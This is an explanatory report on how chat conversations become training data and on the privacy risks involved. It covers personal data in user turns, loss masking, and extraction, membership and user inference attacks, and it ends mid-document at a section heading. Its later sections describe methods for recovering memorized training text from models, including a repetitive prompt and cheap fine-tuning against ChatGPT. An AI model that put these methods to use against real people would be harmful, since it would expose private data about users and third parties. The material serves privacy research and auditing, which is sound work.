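# Privacy and consent when chat models are trained on users' conversations

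## How a user's conversation becomes training data

Chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer users' messages with a language model, a very large set of numbers (parameters) that a company has adjusted step by step by running the model over text. Most of that text comes from the public web and from collections that the company obtains from partners, but some comes from the product's own users. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations with it, unless they opt out.

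Companies want these chats because they show what people ask for in practice and how they react when an answer doesn't help. That same real-world use also raises a privacy problem. People write to a chatbot to get help, often in some detail, and the company then uses the text to train models, a purpose separate from the conversation.

### One chat, from the window to the training set

Tom, an invented user, has a broken boiler. He tells the model that his flat at 14 Mill Lane has had no heating since Monday, that his daughter Ella has asthma, and that he needs a letter to the landlord, Mr Okafor. The model writes a letter that opens "Dear Mr Okafor". Tom says it is too long and should leave out the asthma, and the model writes a shorter one. The chat now holds two user turns (messages from the person) and two replies (messages from the model).

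The company first saves a user's conversation in its records, where the user can reopen it. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google automatically deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period. While the user's activity setting is on, Google also uses the saved chats to train its generative models.

Only some stored chats become training data. The company leaves out chats from users who have refused, then removes duplicates and junk. Work on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, gives an idea of how much is removed. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) started with 478,498 English conversations and kept 384,336 after removing near-duplicates. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) started with a release of one million and kept 135,901 after a clean-up that removed many recurring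 prompt templates. People also take part in the selection. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones.

Next the company tries to remove the link between the text and the person. OpenAI (2025) describes separating conversations from user accounts and masking personal information before training. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID and filters or obfuscates sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. OpenAI has publicly released one masking tool, Privacy Filter. This small model finds eight kinds of personal detail (names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords) and replaces each with a label. In Tom's chat, it should replace the names and the street address. The asthma, the daughter,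 the boiler and the quarrel with the landlord would probably stay, because none of the eight categories covers health or family circumstances. OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymization tool and can miss uncommon identifiers.

In formatting, the last step before training, software joins the chat into one long string and puts a marker at the start of each turn to show the speaker's role. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a layout in which a system message with general instructions comes first, then the user's message, then the assistant's. The markers let the training software distinguish Tom's words from the model's.

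### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It is trained to predict the next token. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. Later, it gives high probability to "right", "around" or "back".

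Training reduces a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss rises as this probability falls, from about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 to about 6.9 at 0.001. After each batch of examples, the training software shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.

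Nothing forces the developer to count every token equally. The general form for a conversation is a weighted sum:

L = − Σₜ wₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it based on all the earlier tokens, and wₜ is a weight the developer chooses. Full-sequence loss sets w = 1 everywhere, so training rewards the model for predicting both user turns and replies. Response-only loss sets w = 0 on user turns and w = 1 on replies, so the model still processes the user turns, but only its predictions of the replies count. Setting the loss on chosen tokens to zero is called loss masking. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes it as a factor of 1 on reply tokens and 0 on input tokens, and applies it to whole conversations, so the model learns each reply with all the earlier turns as context.

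Three words from Tom's chat show the difference between full-sequence and response-only loss. For simplicity, each word is one token and the probabilities are invented. Just before Tom types his landlord's name, "Okafor", the model gives it a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. In the reply, the model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.5 and, because the landlord's name is already in the context, gives "Okafor" 0.9, for losses of 0.7 and 0.1. Full-sequence loss adds up to 7.7, nearly all of it from a private surname in the user's message. Training therefore pushes the model to assign that name a higher probability after those particular words. Response-only loss is 0.8 and excludes the user's message, so it removes that push. Both settings still count the name in the reply, which a later section discusses.

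The weight on the user's text can also be set between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.2 on the user turn, the same three words would give about 2.2. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) gave prompts and responses separate weights, each chosen from 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and trained 525 models across five base models and three data sets. They divided the sum by the number of tokens with nonzero weight, which turns the total into an average. They studied how well the models perform, not privacy. In practice, even counting tokens "everywhere" can leave some out. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) counts both the instruction and the answer but not the fixed tokens of the template, such as role markers.

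Text with a weight of zero still affects training. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the masked input remains available to the model and affects both its predictions of the reply and the resulting changes to its parameters. Tom's message therefore shapes what the model learns to write in reply. Finding out how much of the message itself remains in the parameters requires measurement.

### The routes by which user text enters training

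The most direct route is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing model further on example conversations. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes two ways of collecting the examples: users hand over transcripts, or a provider hosts a chatbot and keeps what people type into it. The developer then decides whether the loss counts user turns as well as the model's replies. Response-only loss is the usual choice according to Chatterjee and colleagues, but Furukawa and Oprea use full-sequence loss in their main experiments and response-only loss in a secondary test. In one variant of SFT, someone replaces the model's reply with a better one. Tom's request would then remain as context, and the new model would learn to produce a letter that Tom never saw.

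A company could also mix chats into the general text from which a model first learns language. That stage ordinarily gives every token a weight of 1, so the model would learn from Tom's message as it would from a web page, unless the developer masked user turns there too.

Models that simulate users are trained to predict the user's messages, with the assistant's replies as context, which reverses the usual arrangement. Developers want such models so they can test an assistant against a realistic imitation of a person, including typing shortcuts and half-explained requests. Naous and colleagues turned 343,951 WildChat conversations into just over a million training samples, in each of which the model has to predict the user's next message or the end of the chat. On messages from users outside the training set, the average loss per token of their larger model was about 1.7, against 3.3 for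 an ordinary assistant model of the same size. Because the test users were new, that gap reflects a general grasp of how people write to chatbots and doesn't measure how much the model memorized about the people it trained on. The approach has since grown in scale, with *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* fine-tuning models of up to 27 billion parameters on nearly 130,000 conversations. *TRACER* (2026) extends it to private logs, building its simulator from a corpus of 36,841 customer-service dialogues on a commercial platform, some of them about healthcare and legal advice, after a step that removed personally identifiable information.

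Developers can also use user text to train a reward model, a second model that rates replies. A message such as Tom's "too long" then serves as a label marking the first letter as unsatisfactory, and the reward model learns to give similar letters a lower rating. The reward model reads the conversation, but its loss measures the error in its rating, so it isn't trained to predict Tom's words. Feedback like Tom's is sparse. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages and found that about 82% expressed no explicit feedback and 17% were negative. Most of the messages without explicit feedback were new requests.

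Reinforcement learning from feedback uses such ratings to train the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes responses, the developer rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. If Tom's first message were the prompt, the model would write new letters to Mr Okafor, and the update would train the model only on those letters. The weighted sum above still roughly describes this. In the simplest version of the method, user tokens have a weight of zero, and the weight on each token of the model's letter depends on the letter's rating and is negative when the letter did worse than expected. Research has moved towards taking feedback directly from ordinary chats. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*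 (2025) describes training a model on users' long-term conversation histories and their replies to its answers. It proposes running the method continuously on a deployed model, though its own experiments used a fixed data set.

### What providers have documented

Several of these routes are publicly documented. OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI also says that its human feedback for reinforcement learning comes partly from users whose settings permit it. Google says it uses its reviewers' suggested replies to improve its models' responses.

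The summaries of training content required by EU law confirm that users' conversations can become training data, but give few details. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to opt-outs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, reports that the company uses chats and coding sessions where the user has allowed it or has sent feedback. It also lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" within the training corpus, but does not specify how many of those prompts came from customers. Neither summary gives the weight on user turns in training or mentions simulated users. OpenAI's also does not specify the stage of training at which chats are used.

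The research literature therefore shows that a company could train on customers' chats with full-sequence loss, include them in general training text, or build user simulators from them. None of these documents establishes or rules out that OpenAI or Anthropic does any of this. Response-only loss is likewise a convention among researchers, and readers cannot assume that a particular product is trained that way without asking the company.

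### Leakage and permission

Memorization occurs when a model stores specific training text, beyond general patterns. Extraction means recovering that text by querying the model. Companies tend to play down memorization. OpenAI, for example, tells its users that models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on" and only adjust their parameters. This is accurate about the form of storage, since a model contains no file with Tom's letter in it, but the adjusted parameters may still be enough to reproduce the letter. Schwarzschild and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, open their paper by noting that language models can reproduce training passages and personal information.

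Whether Tom's details can leak from the finished model thus depends on the weights in the loss, the filtering and how often a detail recurs, and experiments can test it. Experiments can't settle whether the company may use his chat at all, which is a question of law and consent. The company may have had no right to use the chat even if the model never reveals a word of it. And even with Tom's full agreement, the model could give out the name of Mr Okafor, who never used the product or agreed to anything. A company's legal basis for using chats may also be something other than consent. For users under EU or UK data protection law, Google relies on its "legitimate interests" when it uses chats to improve its models, and asks for consent only for a few features, such as using audio recordings to improve its services.

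## What personal data user turns contain, and about whom

Users' chats contain some phone numbers and passwords, but far more about jobs, illnesses, money and family, and much of this information concerns people other than the user. Chat companies rarely release their logs, so researchers study conversations that users have published, shared or donated. Each source gives a slightly different picture of the data companies hold.

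### Where the conversations come from

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early public collection, contains a million conversations that users at about 210,000 IP addresses had with 25 models. The researchers gathered them on a free website that required no registration, where users consented by accepting the terms of use. They tried to remove conversations containing personal data and left the rest as users had typed them.

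Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked for consent more explicitly when they collected *WildChat*, the dataset behind several of the user simulators described earlier. They offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for transcripts. Visitors had to accept an agreement on collection, use and sharing, then confirm a pop-up that read "I agree that my data may be published or shared." The 2024 release contains 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Before releasing it, the team ran software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each IP address with a hash, a code that hides the address but stays the same between visits. According to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), the newest version also leaves out some users who asked to be removed.

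Neither collection represents ordinary users well. Most LMSYS users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. WildChat required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted sexual or forbidden content. Others may have held back because they knew strangers would read their chats.

Donated histories avoid some of these problems. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT histories under EU data protection law and hand them over. The histories go back as far as December 2022, so the donors wrote most of their messages with no study in mind. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses histories from more than a thousand paid donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. People with the most private chats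 may have declined to take part in either study.

Researchers and journalists have also collected chats that users made public through a product's "share" link. The Washington Post analyzed 47,000 shared ChatGPT conversations that the Internet Archive had preserved. Slashdot notes in its summary that some of these users may not have known their chats would stay online.

### How often users disclose personal data

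Published estimates of how many conversations contain personal data run from 8% to more than 70%, mostly because researchers count different things. The highest comes from *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), which used a commercial detector on 5,000 English WildChat conversations, one per IP address. The detector flagged something in over 70% of them, even though WildChat's makers had already removed the personal data they could find. But it also flags organizations and web addresses, mistakes some computer code for web addresses, and can't distinguish a real person's name from a character's, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to how many chats expose a real person. The lowest estimate comes from *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), which found privacy risks in 8% of 100,342 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini conversations that people had chosen to share with someone.

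In donated histories, which are closer to what a company stores, Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. Zaman and Garimella found it in 34.5% of 1,242,109 user messages. Both teams used a language model to label the data, and when Karnam and colleagues checked the model's labels for personal data, 79% were right. Somewhere between a fifth and a third of user messages probably contain personal data.

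Most of the personal data in user turns is ordinary. Among the messages that Zaman and Garimella flagged, 25% concerned jobs or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, 12% mood or personality, and 11% location. Only 2% fell under personal identifiers and another 2% under account credentials. The figure for identifiers is probably too low. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which used histories from the same donors, reports that software replaced names, phone numbers and similar details as soon as the files arrived.

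What people disclose often depends on the task. More than half of the job-search and email-drafting conversations in Karnam and colleagues' data contained personal data, about the same share as for health and mental health. Application letters include a work history, and emails are addressed to someone. In WildChat, Mireshghallah and colleagues' detector flagged personal data in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Disclosure also became more common over time. The share of participants in Karnam and colleagues' data who disclosed something personal rose from 60% to 70% early on to more than 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

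Estimates of how many conversations contain health information depend heavily on the definition. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations, but their definition included diets, exercise plans, and an age or occupation given as background to a health question. In the same four countries, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) classed between 5.4% (Pakistan) and 11.6% (Brazil) of conversations as health-related at all. Zaman and Hoque rated only 3.6% of conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, and 632 contained a medical record number or similar patient identifier.

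Users' turns contain personal data more often in emotional conversations. Karnam and colleagues report that over 35% of turns contained personal data when users treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant.

### What can identify a person

Some items, such as an email address or a passport number, can identify a person on their own. The Washington Post's 47,000 chats contained more than 550 different email addresses and 76 phone numbers, according to passages quoted in *ChatGPT usage*. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a genuine passport number in WildChat. They also checked the strings that the detector had labelled as international bank account numbers. Most were access keys for online services, which are just as sensitive, and none were bank account numbers.

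Other details identify someone only in combination. Zaman and Hoque's example, with the specifics altered, is a 28-year-old woman in Mumbai who has just tested positive for dengue fever. That description fits many people in a city that size, but it might fit only one in a village or if it appeared with an employer's name. Such combinations can also build up across conversations. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's hashed addresses could let researchers link one user's chats, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses them to do so, though it presents the results with caution.

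Even when users don't state personal facts, a long chat history gives clues through its topics, language and writing style. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users openly described their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. For most users whose country or gender it got right, it needed no more than the first 5% of their messages. Some guesses were easy, such as Brazil for users who wrote in Portuguese, while others relied on stereotypes. The model mistook almost half of the women for men, often because they asked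 technical questions, and it put nobody aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket. The experiment shows that a cleaned log can still reveal traits of the person who wrote it, but it did not test whether anyone could identify that person by name.

The log can also contain the product's inferences about the user. ChatGPT's "memory" feature stores short notes about the user for later chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from 80 people. About 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. The system had created 96% of the notes without being asked.

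Pasted documents add many details at once, including some irrelevant to the request. In a small laboratory study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), eight of ten participants shared most of the sensitive information in their task material and showed no sign of thinking about protecting it. One participant left out the "from" and "to" lines of emails at first but stopped doing so in later tasks. Users paste medical documents often enough that *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which sorts health questions from large chat collections, has a category for questions about excerpts from clinical notes and reports.

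Users can also share personal data by uploading a scanned letter, a photograph or a spreadsheet of customers, without typing any of the contents. The rates above come from the text of messages, so they are little help in estimating how much personal data attachments contain. An auditor would have to open the files separately.

### One chat, line by line

Lena, a hypothetical physiotherapist, asks a chatbot to help her answer a patient's complaint and pastes in the patient's email. The company that runs the chatbot then checks the log with a pattern matcher, software that looks for text in a fixed format, such as an email address with its @ or an eleven-digit British phone number.

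| Text in Lena's turns | What it reveals, and about whom | Pattern matcher |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm the only physio in Wendlemere" | Lena's job and town, which together identify her | Misses it |
| "I was off that week with my MS" | Lena's illness | Misses it |
| "Marek covered for me and lost the notes" | A colleague's first name and his mistake at work | Misses it |
| Pasted: "Joan Harlow" | The patient's full name | Misses it |
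| Pasted: "joan.harlow@example.com, 020 7946 0123" | The patient's email address and phone number | Finds both |
| Pasted: "since my hip operation I can't lift my grandson" | The patient's health and family | Misses it |
| "keep it short, I'm getting the kids from my ex at 5 and he's drinking again" | Lena's children, and her former husband's drinking | Misses it |
| "thx but thats way too formal lol" | Lena's writing style | Misses it |

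The matcher finds two items, and both belong to Joan, who never used the chatbot. A tool that recognizes names, like the one WildChat added to its pattern rules, would probably also catch Marek, Joan Harlow and Wendlemere, but the illness, the operation and the drinking would remain (a later section covers how well such tools work). Lena never names her former husband, so there is no name to remove, but anyone who recognizes Lena will know who he is.

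### Other people's data

When one person's disclosure exposes someone else, researchers call the problem interdependent privacy, a term that *IDP-Bench* (2026) uses in its title. The problem is common in chats. In Karnam and colleagues' data, information about family or friends was the second most frequent type of personal data, almost level with locations and ahead of health. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* found that between 46% and 64% of health conversations, depending on the country, concerned the user's own health. The rest included questions about dependants and other people, and cases where the classifier couldn't tell.

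A user can reveal a lot about someone else in a single chat. One WildChat user pasted a recommendation letter that described a student's courses and marks. In a chat from the Washington Post's collection, a man wanted a letter persuading his ex-wife to let him see their children, and included names and locations.

At work, the other person is often a patient or customer. In *Caution* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) said it had received several reports of data breaches in which employees had shared patients' or customers' data with a chatbot. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) describes a similar leak at the municipality of Eindhoven, where staff uploaded personal data about citizens and colleagues to public AI tools. These sources don't show how often such leaks happen.

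Fiction makes personal data about people other than the user hard to count. Users write many stories with chatbots, often sexual ones, and a reader can't easily tell whether a character is invented or real. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) deals with this by extracting only what users disclose about themselves in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. This keeps invented characters out of the results, but it also leaves out real people whom users mention.

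People whom users mention in conversations, such as a landlord or the student in a recommendation letter, have not consented to the use of their data. Even WildChat, which took care to request consent in two steps, asked only users, and asked them about "my data". A later section covers the legal position of the people mentioned and whether an opt-out counts as permission.

### How user turns differ from web text

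Chats differ from the large amounts of personal data that language models already learn from on the public web. Somebody published each web page, whether or not the people on it agreed, and others could read it before any model was trained on it. Lena wrote her message to get one email answered. If a model trained on it later reveals Joan's operation, it may be disclosing information that was never public.

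Web text also tends to exist in many copies, whereas a message like Lena's may appear only once in the training data. But some user turns are copied from the web, such as jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. Zhao and colleagues found one jailbreak prompt 3,903 times in WildChat, sent by 211 users.

Personal facts can recur too, but in different words. Karnam and colleagues' participants averaged 461 conversations each, and someone with a chronic illness might mention it in dozens of them. Zaman and Garimella found that disclosures continue at a fairly steady pace: 52% of a typical user's flagged messages came in the first half of their history. Removing duplicates before training would delete most copies of the jailbreak prompt but leave nearly every mention of the illness.

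## How training conversations are recovered from a model

After a company has trained a model on a user's messages, someone who can query the model may be able to extract parts of them. Researchers study this risk by running extraction attacks themselves, along with two kinds of inference attack. Membership inference estimates whether the model trained on a text the attacker already has. User inference estimates whether the model trained on anything a particular person wrote.

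How much an attacker can recover depends on their access to the model. Someone using a chat product can only send messages and read replies. Some developer interfaces also return the model's token probabilities. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, an attacker can compute any token's probability and control the markers that separate the turns. Attackers who can add their own examples to the training data have further methods, which a later section covers.

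Models can also reveal training data without an attack. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found a memorized training passage among 1,000 GPT-3 outputs that OpenAI had published.

### Continuing a known text

An attacker who knows how a training document begins can prompt the model with that beginning and see whether it produces the rest. Carlini, Liu and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They added one sentence containing a US social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When given the start of the sentence and the first few digits of the number, the model produced the rest.

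The 2020 attack targeted GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages, and did not need a particular document to start from. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, some with no prompt and some prompted with short snippets of web text. A passage is probably memorized if it is much more predictable to GPT-2 than other measures suggest, so the team ranked the passages by comparing GPT-2's predictions with measures such as a smaller model's predictions and how much a file-compression program could shrink the text. Of 1,800 high-ranking passages, 604 contained text from the training data. Among these, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private individuals.

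Knowing the preceding text made recovery much more reliable. The researchers had found 273 of the memorized passages by prompting GPT-2 with web snippets, but giving it the same snippet again did not reliably reproduce any of them. When they supplied all the text before each passage, GPT-2 reproduced nearly all of the passages with high probability.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, have terms for these two situations. Memorized text is "discoverable" if the model completes it from its true beginning, and "extractable" if an attacker without the training data can find a prompt that produces it. In earlier studies they cite, roughly 1% of the training data was discoverable in many models with prompts of about 50 tokens. A stranger doesn't have the opening of Lena's chat, but Joan has part of it because Lena pasted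 in Joan's own email. Joan could prompt the model with that email to look for what Lena typed after it.

These percentages are for old models and don't apply to current ones. Researchers still use the method, including in a 2026 study of hospital records, described below.

### Large-scale extraction from ChatGPT

Simple continuation is difficult in chat products because the software places whatever the user types inside a user turn, which the model answers instead of continuing. Nasr and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, then a model behind ChatGPT, with random snippets, and only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote were in passages copied from known web text. The figure was about 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training.

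The researchers then found that a certain repetitive request eventually made GPT-3.5 drop its chat style and write unrelated text, some of it memorized. They needed only paid access to the model, with no knowledge of its training data. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text in a nine-terabyte collection of public web text. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal data, such as email addresses, phone numbers and birthdays.

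The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports that the same $200 recovered 27,171 passages, and it adds a stronger attack. The team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train chat models on 1,000 examples of continuing a text. When then prompted with random five-token snippets, GPT-3.5 produced memorized text in 23.7% of outputs and GPT-4 in 20.5%, up from 0.3% and 1.0% before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning cost $3 and $30 respectively. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was more resistant to the repetitive request, with $113 of queries yielding text from 23 training documents.

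The researchers developed these attacks in late 2023 and early 2024. The repetitive request no longer works, and ChatGPT now uses newer models. But the experiments showed that chat training can hide memorized text without removing it, and a 2026 experiment described below suggests the same is true of recent models.

### Extracting data from the later stages of training

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover data from SFT and reinforcement learning, the stages at which chats are most likely to enter a model. The markers that separate turns usually appear only in those stages, so the researchers gave open-weight models little more than the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue. The models produced a user message and often an answer, and many of these closely resembled training examples.

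One target was OLMo 2. Its developers have published its training data, so the team could search all 939,000 of its SFT examples for the closest match to each output. When they compared the texts character by character, almost no output reached the usual threshold of 90% similarity. They then compared meanings, using embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together when texts mean similar things), and found at least ten times as much memorized material. In one case the model had reproduced a maths problem and its worked solution but changed some of the wrong answer options, which lowered the character score to about 70%.

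Neither comparison is enough on its own for personal data. A paraphrase of the passage about Joan's hip operation would fail the character test but still reveal her health information. A similar complaint with another patient's name could pass the meaning test but reveal nothing about Joan.

The team also extracted data used in reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way on problems with known answers, wrote out some of its training questions word for word. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards the model's answers and doesn't directly train it to predict the questions. The probability of the model producing some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before this training to 10⁻⁵ after it, and Barbero and colleagues could not explain how. The questions were not private chats, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model learns nothing specific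 about text given a weight of zero in training.

The attack works only if the attacker controls the turn markers. Providers of closed models insert the markers themselves, so the attack doesn't work directly on a product like ChatGPT. An attacker might be able to imitate the markers, but the team tested only open models.

### Testing whether a text or a person was in the data

Membership inference reveals less than extraction, since the attacker must already have the text. It can still help an auditor, or in principle a user who suspects that a company trained on their chat despite their refusal. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that needs the exact text and its token probabilities under both the fine-tuned model and either the original base model or a comparable public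 model. Someone with only a chat window has neither set of probabilities.

The attack uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model's top guess gets wrong. For each one, it calculates how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token. It then divides the total increase by the total decrease. If three such tokens changed by +0.8, +0.4 and −0.3, the score would be 1.2 / 0.3 = 4. A high score suggests that the model was fine-tuned on the text, because training raises the probability of the correct token even where the model still ranks another token higher.

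Tested on GPT-2 with passages from Wikipedia, the attack detected 66.3% of training texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of other texts. At a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it detected 14.0%. The stricter threshold matters when few of the texts being tested are training texts. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 messages, 100 of which were in the training data. At the looser threshold, the attack would find about 66 of the 100 but also wrongly flag 99 other messages. At the stricter one, it would find 14 and wrongly flag about 10.

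The fine-tuning method made a large difference. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small number of added ones. The table shows the share of training texts detected in a collection of news articles when 1% of other texts were wrongly flagged.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
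| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

These models trained on plain passages, which have no user turns to mask. Membership inference often fails on text from the first stage of training, as Ilić and colleagues acknowledge, because each text appears only a few times among a vast number of others. Fine-tuning sets are smaller, and developers often train on them several times. The risk to a chat therefore depends partly on whether the company uses it in a small, repeated set or mixes it into a very large one.

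User inference doesn't require the training text at all. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, assume that the attacker has a few other samples of the person's writing, can obtain the fine-tuned model's probabilities for them, and has a reference model that never trained on that person's data. The score for m samples is the average log ratio between the two models:

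score = (1/m) Σᵢ log [ p_tuned(xᵢ) / p_reference(xᵢ) ]

If the fine-tuned model predicts the person's writing unusually well compared with the reference model, the attacker concludes that the person's data was in the training set. The researchers tested this on Reddit comments, news sites (treating each site as a "user") and emails from Enron, a collapsed US energy company whose messages a regulator made public. The attack was sometimes nearly perfect, and it worked best on people who had an unusual style, had contributed a large share of the data, or had written texts that shared a feature, such as an email signature.

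The models in that experiment were small and old, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them with full-sequence loss. The results therefore don't show how well the attack would work against a current product trained only on replies. But the conditions are realistic for chats, since many users have hundreds of conversations, and a colleague or former partner may have plenty of their emails. Confirming that someone's data was used can itself reveal something sensitive, for example if the developer fine-tuned the model only on data from people with a rare disease.

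### Exposure

An extraction attempt either recovers a secret or doesn't, so it misses partial memorization. Exposure, a measure introduced in *The Secret Sharer*, can detect it. The tester invents a secret (a canary), adds it to the training data, and after training ranks every possible value of the secret by the probability the model gives it. Then:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

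A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and log₂ 10,000 is about 13.288. If the true code ranks first, the exposure is 13.29 bits, the maximum, because log₂ 1 is zero. If it ranks 100th, the exposure is 13.288 − log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. A model that had learned nothing about the code would rank it around 5,000th on average, for an exposure of about 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. At 6.64 bits, an attacker who tries codes in the model's order will reach the right one on the 100th attempt, even if the model never writes it out.

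A secret can have high exposure even if the model doesn't produce it. In one of Carlini and colleagues' 2018 tests, the canary was the number 281265017. The trained model ranked it first among a billion candidates and gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. But the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, so always choosing the most likely next digit would have missed the number. For this reason, Schwarzschild and colleagues measure exposure and recovery separately in their canary experiments, which a later section describes.

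An auditor who receives an exposure score also needs to know how many candidates the tester ranked. A score of 13 is the highest possible for a four-digit code. For a nine-digit number, the maximum is about 30, and a score of 13 still leaves more than 100,000 guesses.

### What failure and success show

A failed extraction attempt shows only that the prompts, number of tries and checking method used found nothing. Small changes to the prompt can have large effects. Given the opening digits of pi, GPT-2 continued them correctly for 25 digits. When Carlini and colleagues put the words "pi is" in front, it did so for 799. More tries also recover more text. In a 2023 attack on open models, Nasr and colleagues were still finding new memorized text at an almost constant rate after generating several hundred billion tokens.

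Checking can miss memorized text too. The same team searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found nearly twice as many memorized passages as they had by checking those outputs against their nine-terabyte collection. A model may also have memorized text that ordinary prompts don't bring out. In the 2025 version of the work, Llama 2's chat model produced no memorized text in response to 1,000 prompts, but after the researchers fine-tuned it to continue text, 3.7% of its outputs contained some.

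A correct name in the output doesn't prove memorization. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on German hospital records, then prompted them with the 50 tokens before a person's name. Google's Gemma 3 12B produced the correct name 51 times before fine-tuning and only 40 times after it. When also given the first letter of the name, the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B went from 25 correct names to 91. Without the counts from before fine-tuning, a reader might have attributed all of these names to the hospital data.

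A model can sometimes guess a name from clues in the prompt, such as "Joan Harlow" from the email address "joan.harlow@example.com". *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examined leakage tests in 32 languages and concluded that such clues explain most of the reported leakage better than memorization does. This criticism is convincing for tests in which the prompt resembles the answer. But such clues don't explain the long passages from ChatGPT that matched web text word for word, because the prompts were unrelated to them.

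### Reinforcement learning can bring memorized data back

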